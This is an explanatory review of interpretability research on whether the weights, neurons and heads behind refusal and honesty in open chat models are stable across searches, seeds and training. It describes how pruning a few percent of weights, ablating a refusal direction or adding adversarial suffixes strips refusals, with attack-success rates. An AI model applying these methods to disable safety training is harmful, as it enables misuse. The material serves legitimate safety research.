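# Whether the Sparse Subnetworks Behind Refusal and Honesty Are Stable Across Seeds, Scale and Further Training

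## What a safety subnetwork is and what it would mean for one to be stable

Developers of chat models train them to decline harmful requests and to give true answers. Several research groups have looked for the parts responsible for these behaviours in open-weight models, whose internal numbers, or weights, anyone can download. Some report that these parts are few. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimate that they make up about 3% of the weights in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. A subnetwork is a subset of a model's parts, and a safety subnetwork is one on which refusal or honesty depends.

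If a few components carry refusal, a developer might find them once, freeze them, and then let customers retrain or compress the rest of the model without losing the refusals. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) names this as a central motive for searching for such components. For the plan to work, a second search with other prompts has to find the same components, and they have to keep producing refusals after the model changes. Even that may not be enough. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had found, the model resisted only minor modifications, and they suspect that fine-tuning builds new pathways around the frozen weights.

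### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer l as

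h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the vector, a the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and f the output of its feed-forward layer. Each layer only adds to what is already there. Researchers call the running vector at each text position the residual stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns proportions to that position and all earlier ones, averages transformed copies of their vectors in those proportions, transforms the average again, and adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. Leaving out constants, it multiplies the vector x by a matrix W₁, applies a non-linear function σ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂, which gives f = W₂σ(W₁x). Each entry of σ(W₁x) is one neuron. The weights are the individual entries of all these matrices, which training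 adjusts.

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 11,008 neurons. In total it has 1,024 heads, about 352,000 neurons and nearly seven billion weights. Three per cent of that model could mean 31 heads or 200 million weights, so "sparse" means little without the unit. The meaning of "neuron" also varies. It is normally one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, but Wei and colleagues use the word for a single weight, and in one of the methods that Li and colleagues test it means a whole row or column of a matrix.

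A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for every component, that records which components belong to a subnetwork. Rai and colleagues define a circuit as the part of the model's computational graph responsible for a specific behaviour, and a subnetwork counts as a circuit only if it passes a causal test. The usual test is ablation, which means switching the components off and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

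### How a model gets its weights

Pretraining starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations, including refusals. Next, in preference training or reinforcement learning, people or an automatic grader rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely.

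After a model is released, customers often fine-tune it on new data, quantize it (store each weight at lower precision, for example 4 bits) or prune it (set some weights to zero). These steps don't renumber the model's parts, so a researcher can ask whether head 7 of layer 12 does the same job after fine-tuning as it did in the base model. If two models started from different random weights, there is no reason to expect head 7 in one to correspond to head 7 in the other.

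### Refusal and honesty as measurements

To measure refusal, a researcher sends the model a list of harmful requests, labels each reply, and reports the attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model complies with. This rate depends on how the replies are labelled. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the reply lacked stock refusal phrases. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) consider that test unreliable, because a model can apologise and then comply, or deflect a request without using any of those phrases. The common alternative is to have another language model judge the replies, but judges also disagree. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two judge models sorted replies into refusal, partial compliance and compliance. They agreed 89% of the time, for a score of 0.62 on a scale where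 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests, so *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also reports over-refusal, the share of benign requests that the model declines. Most studies also measure utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks unrelated to safety. Without this measure, researchers couldn't distinguish a safety component from one that the model needs to read the question.

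Honesty is harder to measure. Most experiments test truthfulness, meaning whether an answer matches the facts, often using questions that have a popular wrong answer. An answer is honest in the strict sense if it matches what the model internally represents as true, so testing honesty requires independent evidence about that internal state. If removing a component lowers a truthfulness score, the component might store facts or support a general habit of caution, and the score alone can't distinguish these roles from honesty.

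### The refusal direction

The best-known internal account of refusal involves no subnetwork. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. To find it, a researcher runs some harmful and some harmless requests through the model, records the residual stream at one chosen layer and position, and averages each group. Joad and colleagues, who follow the same recipe, use 32 requests per group. The refusal direction r is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

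r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Ablating the direction means replacing each residual-stream vector x by

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r. The formula subtracts that component and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, so r·x′ = r·x − (r·r)(r·x) = 0 when r has length one. After this change the model mostly stops refusing harmful requests, while adding a multiple of r to x makes it refuse harmless ones.

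It is tempting to read this as the discovery of a very small safety subnetwork, but a direction is not a set of components. The stream at any point is the sum of the token's initial vector e and the outputs c₁, c₂, … of all earlier heads and feed-forward layers, so its extent along r is a sum as well:

r·x = r·e + r·c₁ + r·c₂ + …

The direction r can be the same whether a handful of components supply nearly all of that total or hundreds each supply a little. Ablating r doesn't distinguish these cases, because it removes whatever any component wrote along r at every layer. Kazemi and colleagues draw the same contrast between a neuron, which is one coordinate at one layer, and the direction, which operates across the whole network. Retraining could therefore change which heads write r but leave r intact, or it could leave the same heads writing a somewhat different r.

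Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two such findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones in which every direction can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safety training) suppresses refusal, the model may still represent the request as harmful.

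Joad and colleagues computed 11 directions from different kinds of request, including hate speech, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 to the model's residual stream raised refusal and over-refusal together in nearly the same way. Removing directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or impossible for it, so other internal structure must support those refusals.

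### Same parts or same behaviour

"Stable" can mean two things, which the literature often conflates. Component stability means that the same weights, neurons or heads produce the behaviour after a change in seed, scale or training. Functional stability means that the behaviour, or the method of computing it, survives the change, even if it now relies on different components. Functional stability is enough for someone who only wants a safe model, but a developer who plans to freeze a mask or monitor a particular head also needs component stability.

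Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different connections can perform the same function. They used a copying task in which the model must produce D after A B C D … A B C. They ran an automatic circuit search 75 times on five models from the public Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, changing only how common the tokens were in the pretraining data. The circuits differed in their connections, but connections found only for tokens of one frequency also helped with tokens of other frequencies. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on tokens of the same frequency also gave different circuits. They conclude that the search picks one member of a family of interchangeable circuits.

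To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that demonstrably relied on different components, and the same procedure did find a divergence. Copying is far simpler than refusal, so these results don't establish that safety circuits are interchangeable, but they do mean that two different masks are weak evidence for two different mechanisms.

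### Training seeds, search seeds and sampling seeds

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and studies that report results "across seeds" may have varied quite different things.

A *training seed* fixes the initial weights or the order of the training data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) changed both together. They released nine new pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten seeds per size including the original Pythia run. The numbering of components doesn't correspond across such runs, so components have to be compared by what they do. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads by their attention scores, which measure how strongly each token draws on each other token. These scores refer to the text, so they have the same meaning in every run.

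A *search seed* changes the random choices made in looking for a subnetwork, above all the choice of prompts, while the model stays fixed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They reran the whole search on 100 resampled datasets and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. They separately measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which a circuit's output differs from the full model's. Small changes in data or settings produced very different circuits. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in the circuits the model uses for different prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates the effect of resampling prompts from the effect of rephrasing them, and attributes the latter to templates that activate distinct circuits in the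 model. A larger sample would reduce only the variation due to resampling.

A *sampling seed* governs the choice of tokens as the model writes a reply. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is). The judge's label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the likeliest token, the label changed for 5 to 12% of prompts, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. Because the weights were identical throughout, these changes set a noise floor and are not evidence that a subnetwork moved. An experimenter who ablates a head and sees a few borderline prompts change from refusal to compliance has not yet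 shown that the head matters.

### Measuring overlap, and what chance would give

When two searches cover the same numbered components, the standard comparison is the Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union (IoU). For sets A and B,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. What counts as a low value depends on how large the sets are. Suppose each set includes every component independently with probability p. A given component is in both with probability p², and in at least one with probability 2p − p². Among the components in the union, then, the expected share that belongs to both is

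p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

*Average Jaccard Index of Random Graphs* (Feng, Guo and Hu, 2023) proves that p/(2 − p) is the exact expected overlap for random sets of this kind, under a convention for the case where both are empty. For p = 3%, this is 0.03/1.97, or about 0.015. An observed overlap of 0.15 is therefore about ten times the chance level, and it means that about 26% of each set also appears in the other. For dense masks the same overlap could be below chance, since two random halves of a network overlap by 0.33.

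How much chance overlap varies also depends on the number of components. By the variance formula of Feng and colleagues, the overlap between random 3% selections from a matrix of 16.8 million weights typically differs from the expected 0.015 by only about 0.0001. For 1,024 heads, the typical deviation is about 0.016, as large as the expected value. For small sets, it is better to calculate the probability of the overlap directly. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) tests the overlap between two sets of ten heads with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. In a model with 1,024 heads, sharing three heads out of ten gives an overlap of only 0.18, but random draws would share at least three heads less than once in ten thousand times.

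Many safety studies subtract the components that also matter for ordinary tasks before comparing the rest. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026) calculates the chance level as p(1−p) / (2 − p(1−p)) when all the sets involved are independent and have the same density p. At 3% density this is again about 0.015, so subtraction does not explain a low score.

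An overlap score depends heavily on how many sets are compared at once. Li and colleagues divide the number of components found by all ten of their searches by the number found by at least one. If every search selected 3% of the weights, with four-fifths of each selection a fixed core and the rest random, the same ratio would be 0.67 for any two sets but 0.29 for all ten, because each search adds its own random weights to the union. Chance alone would give almost zero for ten sets, so ten-way and pairwise scores are not directly comparable.

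An overlap above p/(2−p) is still only weak evidence of stability. The formula assumes that every component is equally likely to enter a set, but real searches rank components by an importance score, which estimates how much a behaviour would change without the component. Wei and colleagues use scores in which the size of the weight is a multiplier, so large weights will tend to rank high for refusal, arithmetic and French grammar alike. A fairer test compares the overlap between two refusal masks with the overlap between a refusal mask and a mask for an unrelated task.

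## How safety subnetworks are located and tested

To find a safety subnetwork, researchers usually score every component by its importance to refusal, then remove the high-scoring ones and check whether the model still refuses. Later studies reuse or try to outperform the version that Wei and colleagues applied to Llama 2 in 2024. That version scores individual weights, which Wei and colleagues call "neurons."

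To compute the scores, they took 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public list, and collected Llama 2 7B chat's refusals. They used instructions and answers from Alpaca-Cleaned, another public dataset, as examples of ordinary ability, after filtering out anything related to safety. Each score comes from a sample of 128 prompt-and-response pairs. They kept another 100 AdvBench instructions for testing.

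### Scoring single weights

SNIP, a score from the literature on pruning, estimates how much the loss would change if one weight became zero. The loss here is L(x) = −log p(response | prompt), which is small when the model gives the recorded response a high probability. Zeroing the weight W_ij (row i, column j) changes it by −W_ij. To first order, the loss then changes by that amount times the gradient, or −W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij. SNIP takes the absolute value for each example and then averages over examples:

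I(W_ij) = average over x of |W_ij · ∂L(x)/∂W_ij|

The sign of each gradient is removed before averaging because, on text that the model itself sampled, positive and negative gradients cancel on average and would leave almost nothing. Without the sign, the score doesn't show whether a weight helps or hinders refusal.

Wanda, also from pruning, needs no gradient. Let X_j be the list of values that input j takes across the tokens of the recorded responses. Deleting W_ij removes W_ij · X_j from output i, and the score is the length of what disappears:

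I(W_ij) = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

This measures the change in the immediate output of one matrix. Whether later layers make any use of that output doesn't enter into it.

A matrix with two outputs and three inputs can illustrate both scores. Let the inputs have lengths ‖X_j‖ of 1, 4 and 2 over the refusals, and 3, 2 and 1 over ordinary answers. The gradients in the table are arbitrary.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on refusals | SNIP, refusals | Wanda, refusals | Wanda, ordinary answers |
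|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁₁ | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
| W₁₂ | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| W₁₃ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| W₂₁ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| W₂₂ | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 12 | 6 |
| W₂₃ | −2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4 | 2 |

On the refusals, SNIP ranks W₁₂ and W₂₃ highest in their rows, while Wanda ranks W₁₂ and W₂₂ highest. They differ on the second row because W₂₂ is a large weight with a strong input, but the probability of refusing barely depends on it. SNIP's ranking ignores whether zeroing a weight would raise or lower the loss. Zeroing W₂₃ would raise the loss by about 1.2 and make the refusal less likely, while zeroing W₁₂ would lower it by about 0.5 and make the refusal more likely.

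Wei and colleagues rank weights separately within each row, so every row of every matrix contributes the same share to the top set. Li and colleagues take the top share of each whole matrix. Under either rule, every layer contributes the same share of its weights, so the top set cannot show that one layer matters more than another. Differences between layers can appear only after the next step.

### Subtracting what ordinary tasks need

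A weight can score high on refusals because the model needs it to produce English. To isolate the rest, Wei and colleagues compute the scores twice, once on refusals and once on ordinary answers, and take a set difference:

S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p)

S_safety(q) holds the top q% of weights by refusal score, and S_utility(p) holds the top p% by ordinary score. In the small matrix, suppose each set takes the top-scoring weight in each row, using Wanda. The refusal set is then {W₁₂, W₂₂} and the ordinary set is {W₁₁, W₂₂}. Removing the ordinary set from the refusal set leaves only W₁₂. W₂₂ has by far the highest refusal score, 12, but it drops out because ordinary answers also depend on it. W₁₂ also has ordinary uses, but it stays because its ordinary score of 2 is not the highest in its row.

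By the first-order estimate above, deleting W₁₂ would strengthen refusal. The scores only nominate candidates, and a removal experiment has to do the rest.

The sparsity figures that Wei and colleagues report imply that, in the real model, the subtraction removes about half of the top 5% of weights for refusals, because those weights are also in the top 5% for ordinary answers. This is a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.35, compared with about 0.026 expected by chance. The overlap was lower in feed-forward layers than in attention layers, which they interpret as a sign that feed-forward layers separate the two behaviours better.

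### Ranks instead of weights

Wei and colleagues also cut the matrices along directions instead of single entries. Their method, ActSVD, runs the recorded responses through the model and collects the outputs WX of each matrix. A singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of those outputs they account for. If the columns of U are the top r directions, Π = UUᵀ projects any output onto them, and ΠW is the matrix of rank r that best reproduces the original outputs on those examples. With one projection for refusals (Π_s) and one for ordinary answers (Π_u), the part to remove is

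ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W

From right to left, the expression keeps the part of the output in the refusal directions, then removes any component of that part in the ordinary directions.

Suppose a matrix has only two outputs, the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the ordinary direction is (1, 0). A refusal output of (3, 4) loses (0, 4) and becomes (3, 0). An ordinary output of (5, 0) has a projection of (1.8, 2.4) on the refusal direction. It loses the part of that projection perpendicular to the ordinary direction, (0, 2.4), and becomes (5, −2.4). The coordinate that ordinary answers use is unchanged, but the other one is no longer zero. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that ordinary ability survives, so that has to be measured.

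Removing 2.5% of a matrix's ranks also differs from removing 2.5% of its weights, because subtracting ranks slightly changes nearly every entry. This is more like ablating the refusal direction than applying a mask, and it produces no list of components to compare with those found by a second search.

### What removal did to Llama 2

Wei and colleagues tested the 7B and 13B chat models from 2023. They measured utility as average accuracy on six multiple-choice or yes/no benchmarks, where the intact 7B model scores 0.58. Removing 2.41% of its weights, chosen by SNIP with the set difference, raised attack success on plain harmful requests from 0 to 0.92 and lowered accuracy to 0.51. Removing 2.15% of the 13B model's weights gave attack success of 0.98 and accuracy of 0.53. Removing at most 2.5% of the 7B model's ranks gave attack success of about 0.7 and left accuracy at 0.57 to 0.59. Rank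 removal was less selective in the 13B model, where attack success stayed at or below 0.41 in the settings that kept accuracy near 0.6. In the one setting where attack success reached 0.91, accuracy fell to 0.52.

After a smaller removal, of less than 1% of its weights, the 13B model still refused most plain requests but complied with over 80% of those that carried an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimized to break refusal. The intact model had refused all requests with such a suffix.

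They describe the loss of utility as mild. But guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the six benchmarks offer two answers and the other three offer four. The fall from 0.58 to 0.51 is therefore about a third of the model's margin over guessing. The rank results for the 7B model are better evidence that a model can stop refusing without losing its other abilities.

Without the set difference, removing the top-scoring weights cut accuracy to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Refusals also vanished, but that proves little because the study's stock-phrase test counts gibberish as a successful attack. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead counts nonsense as a failed attack. In that study, measured attack success fell again when more than about three attention heads were removed, because the model began to produce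 meaningless strings.

Another reason to treat 3% as a rough figure is that Wei and colleagues searched a grid of values for p and q and reported the combinations with the best trade-off on 100 test prompts, which came from the same list that supplied the refusals. Other prompts may also yield a different mask. Karamat and Chamon (2026) repeated the weight search on the same 7B model in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* and got a similar result, but they left comparisons with random and large weights to future work.

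In the same 2024 experiments, Wei and colleagues tested a popular alternative, the probe. They trained a linear classifier on each attention head's output alone to tell harmful from harmless instructions. About half of the heads reached an accuracy above 0.95, and the worst head in the 7B model reached 0.78. But removing the best-scoring heads was a poor way to weaken refusal, because the set difference weakened it more at any given level of utility. A probe shows that a head contains information, but when nearly every head contains it, a high score can't identify the heads that use it.

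Zhou and colleagues disabled attention heads in Llama 2 7B chat one at a time and scored each by how much the model's output distribution on harmful requests shifted. They found that a very small number of heads had a large effect on refusal. But the ranking depended on how they disabled the heads. One method made a head weigh all earlier tokens equally, and the other shrank its output to almost nothing. The two methods' top-ten lists had hardly any heads in common.

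Wei and colleagues also removed the weights with the lowest refusal scores, which made the 7B model slightly more resistant to adversarial suffixes and to attacks that manipulate how it samples text. As a baseline, they removed random weights, which hurt safety and pushed accuracy below 0.5 once about 10% were gone. They took the 7B model's gain in resistance as evidence that the scores are valid. In the 13B model, however, removing the weights with the lowest SNIP scores slightly increased resistance, while removing those with the lowest Wanda scores reduced it.

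### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Ablation tests whether refusal depends on a set of components by removing them. If the model stops refusing, refusal needed something in that set. This alone doesn't show that the set is specific to refusal, because deleting the matrix that turns the residual stream into words would also end all refusals. If the model still refuses, the result is ambiguous, since other components may compensate for the missing ones.

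Switching a neuron off by setting its activation to zero can mislead, because this may put the residual stream in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the resulting damage can look like a safety effect. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, instead replaces each neuron's activation with its average. It also repeats the whole search after the first round of ablation to find backup neurons that had compensated for the ablated ones.

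A subnetwork is sufficient for a behaviour if it can produce that behaviour. The strictest test is isolation, in which researchers switch off everything outside the subnetwork and see whether the model still refuses. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran both ablation and isolation on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They learned the masks by gradient descent, with a penalty on the size of the safety circuit, instead of scoring components one at a time. In the Llama model, removing 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of the output units in feed-forward layers (which they call neurons) raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9% and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 5.5 points. When they kept only 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of units in the isolation test, attack success was zero.

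The ablation result is strong, but the isolation result is much weaker than it looks because Yu and colleagues report only attack success for the isolated circuit. A model stripped of about 99% of its parts might refuse everything or produce noise, and either would give an attack success rate of zero. They recognise this problem in another experiment, on hidden triggers planted in a model, where they dismiss a zero attack rate as an artefact because the model's score on a mathematics test had also dropped to zero. To show that the isolated circuit is sufficient for refusal, they would need to show that it declines harmful requests but not harmless ones. The removed set also has ten times as many heads as the isolated one, so necessity and sufficiency apply to different sets of components.

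A less disruptive test of sufficiency copies activations into a network that is otherwise left intact. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) runs an earlier version of a safety-trained model and, at every token, replaces the activations of chosen neurons with their values from the safety-trained model. If the earlier version then behaves safely, those activations are sufficient, given the rest of that version's network. This is a weaker claim than isolating the neurons would support, but the test avoids running a network with parts removed.

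Testing specificity requires two kinds of control. Measuring utility shows whether the damage is confined to refusal, and removing random components shows whether the effect depends on which components are removed or just on how much is removed. The random set should match the candidates in number and location, and preferably in weight magnitude, because SNIP and Wanda both favour large weights, and deleting large weights does more damage anywhere in the network. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* compares its candidates with 300 control neurons distributed across layers in the same proportions. It also corrects for the number of tests, which is essential when screening about a thousand neurons because about fifty would pass a 5% threshold by chance.

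Wei and colleagues report no random control for their main result, the removal of the most safety-critical weights. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide one for newer models in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. They added random noise to 3% of the weights and had GPT-4o judge the replies to requests from HarmBench, another public list of harmful prompts.

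| Model | Attack success, intact | Noise on random weights | Noise on top SNIP weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3% | 16.0% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.2% | 17.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 3.2% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

Wanda gave slightly smaller increases than SNIP. Qi and colleagues' own score, which replaces the loss with a judge model's verdict on safety, gave larger ones. The scores therefore find weights that matter more than random ones. A judge that reads the replies confirms this, which the stock-phrase test could not. The effects are far smaller than in Llama 2, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this to the newer models. The newer experiments added noise to the weights, which is milder than deleting them, and did not use a set difference. The random weights matched the chosen ones only in number, so part of the gap between them may reflect the size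 of the weights.

### Fifty neurons that control the wording

A subnetwork can pass all three tests and still not control the behavior its discoverers were looking for. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) provides the clearest case, using Qwen3 4B. The paper treats each of the model's 350,208 feed-forward neurons as a unit.

The first step was to reduce refusal to one number, F. Just before a model writes its first token, it scores every token in its vocabulary. F is the average score of a few tokens that begin refusals, such as "Sorry", minus the average score of a few that begin compliant replies, such as "Sure". A positive F predicts a refusal. In intact models from three families, the sign of F matched the actual reply on 94 to 100% of harmful prompts.

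Each neuron n then gets a signed importance,

I_n = c_n · Δa_n

where c_n measures how strongly the neuron's output pushes F up or down, and Δa_n is the change in its activation when the harmful prompt is slightly altered. Only a neuron that both reacts to the alteration and influences F scores high. Keeping the sign proved useful. When Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their reaction alone, ablating fifty had less effect than ablating ten, because some of the extra forty pushed the other way.

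They used 16 harmful prompts to pick the top 50 neurons, 0.014% of the total. Ablating these neurons cut the gap by 64%, and by 57% on 200 prompts not used in the search. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Copying the top 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones made the model refuse all six harmless requests they tried. By the usual tests of necessity, sufficiency and specificity, these neurons form a circuit for refusal.

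They then read the ablated model's replies to 520 AdvBench prompts. The format had changed in 80% of them. In 57% of cases, the model had replaced a stock refusal ("I'm unable to assist with that request") with a warning that the act was illegal and unethical, and gave no help with it. Another 18% were unclear, and some of these opened like an article or a story on the harmful theme. Only three replies complied, all with disclaimers. On some prompts about suicide, the ablated model refused more firmly than before.

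The fifty neurons thus affect how a refusal is worded but have little effect on whether the model refuses. The model still gave the warnings even when Liu and colleagues ablated 500 neurons. All three tests used the gap F, which concerns only the first token, and their results hold for F. F predicted refusal well in the intact model, but after the ablation, the way a reply began no longer predicted whether it would help. A test that looks for stock refusal phrases could likewise count many of those warnings as successful attacks.

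One result in the paper fits badly with this reading. The model had refused 14 of the 16 prompts used for the search, and Liu and colleagues report that 12 of those 14 "flipped" to compliance after the same ablation. That is hard to reconcile with 3 out of 520, unless the 16-prompt test, which covered only the first 60 tokens, counted warnings as compliance. The effect also varies between models. The same procedure cut the gap by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and not at all in Gemma 2 9B.

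Summaries of the work can easily lose the distinction between wording and decision. Unit 42, a research group at the authors' employer, Palo Alto Networks, summarised it for security teams. Unit 42 gave the 80% figure and warned that refusal rests on a thin layer that an attacker could disable, but left out that the model almost never complied once that layer was gone.

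## Whether one model contains one safety subnetwork or several

Any claim that a safety subnetwork has changed over time needs a baseline for how much repeated searches of an unchanged model vary. Suppose a researcher locates the refusal weights of a chat model, fine-tunes the model, searches again and gets two masks with a Jaccard overlap of 0.5. If two searches of the original model with different harmful prompts also overlap by only 0.5, the subnetwork may not have moved at all. For refusal, Li and colleagues provide the most systematic measurements of this baseline.

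### Ten searches of the same model

Li and colleagues propose three criteria for a safety region, their term for a safety subnetwork. Reliability means changing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests. Locality means the change doesn't affect the model's other abilities. Convergent identifiability means searches with different safety datasets find the same region, even if each dataset covers a different kind of harm. Earlier studies had tested reliability and locality to some extent, but not convergent identifiability.

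They tested four published methods with several datasets each, ten in the main comparison. One of the ten was the method's original dataset, and the other nine were samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers labelled for harm. Wei and colleagues' method scores individual weights with SNIP or Wanda. SafeNeuron scores rows and columns of matrices and keeps those that consistently rank high on harmful requests. NLSR uses LoRA weights, small matrices trained on top of a model's frozen weights. SafeLayer searches for a run of consecutive layers.

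The table gives the overlap of all ten sets at once. The ranges cover several models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cut-offs.

| Method | Components | Ten-way overlap | After removing utility components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
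| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the methods pick up patterns specific to each dataset, and that a well-defined safety region may not exist.

NLSR's score of 0.01 on Mistral 7B is the weakest evidence for this. NLSR trains new LoRA weights for every dataset, so it doesn't search the same components twice. LoRA also expresses the change to a matrix as a product BA, and for any invertible matrix R, (BR)(R⁻¹A) is the same product. Two training runs could therefore produce the same change to the model, even though the largest entries in their LoRA matrices are in different positions.

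Li and colleagues reproduced only part of SafeLayer's result. SafeLayer first compares the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless questions, which begin to diverge in the middle layers. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with all ten datasets. To find the exact boundaries, SafeLayer then multiplies the weights of a candidate run of layers by a constant and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published counts for Llama 2. The original code was unavailable, so they detected refusals with their own GPT-4 judge, which agreed closely with a human labeller. When they tried three sets of questions on Llama 3 8B, the refusal counts had peaks at layers 13, 16 and 28. So the layers where harmful and harmless requests become distinguishable are stable, but the layers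 that control refusal are not, at least by this test.

### What an overlap of 0.29 allows

The ten-way overlap for SNIP on Llama 2 7B is 0.29 when each set holds the top 1% of weights. The ten sets can't be mostly different from one another, even though that figure seems low.

Let every set have size 1, and let c be the share of each set that belongs to a core common to all ten. The size of the union depends on how the remaining weights are spread. If each of them appears in only one set, the union is c + 10(1 − c). If each appears in nine sets, the union is only c + 10(1 − c)/9. Dividing c by these two unions and solving for c gives the limits for any ten-way overlap J:

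10J / (9 + J) ≤ c ≤ 10J / (1 + 9J)

If J = 0.29, the core could make up anywhere from 31% to 80% of each set. With an 80% core and no other sharing, any two sets overlap by 0.67. With a 31% core, they overlap by 0.86, because they also share most of the weights outside it. The average overlap is lowest, at about 0.5, when the core is about 54% of each set and every other weight is in three or four sets. Two sets then share about two-thirds of their weights on average. By comparison, two random 1% sets would overlap by 0.005.

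The ten-way score also can't rise as sets are added, since the intersection can't grow and the union can't shrink. Using SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B with utility components removed, Li and colleagues found that the size of the final drop depended on the order. It was 3.3% when they added the original dataset first and a PKU-SafeRLHF sample last, and 23.7% when they added the original dataset last. They take this as a failure to converge. A simpler reading is that the sets from nine samples of one source overlap more with each other than with the set from a different source. The pairwise scores support this, because every pair that included the original dataset scored at least 0.10 below every pair that didn't. The source of the prompts therefore affects the score, and researchers who change their prompts between two checkpoints could mistake that effect for a change in the model.

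For SNIP on Llama 2 7B, the ten-way overlap rises from 0.29 for the top 1% of weights to 0.42 for the top 9%. If a small, distinct group of weights far outscored the rest, overlap should be highest when the cut-off matches the size of that group, but it is lowest at the smallest cut-off. This fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that a safety region may exist without a precise boundary.

### Weights that rank high for everything

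Wanda's sets agree far better than SNIP's, but that may have little to do with refusal. One of the two factors in a Wanda score is the size of the weight, which is the same whatever the prompts. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Wanda to score whole matrix rows in Llama 3.1 8B, once on each of two general text collections. The two 30% masks overlapped by 0.99, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Adding up a whole row evens out differences between inputs, so masks of single weights should vary more.

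The subtraction step in Li and colleagues sets a minimum for this effect. With 1% cut-offs for both refusal and ordinary instructions, removing the utility weights lowered Wanda's ten-way overlap on Llama 2 7B by 46%, from 0.57 to 0.31. The common core must have lost at least that share of its weights, and more if the union also shrank. So at least 46% of the weights on which all ten searches agreed also rank in the top 1% for ordinary instructions. The same arithmetic gives at least 31% for SNIP and 74% for SafeNeuron on the same model.

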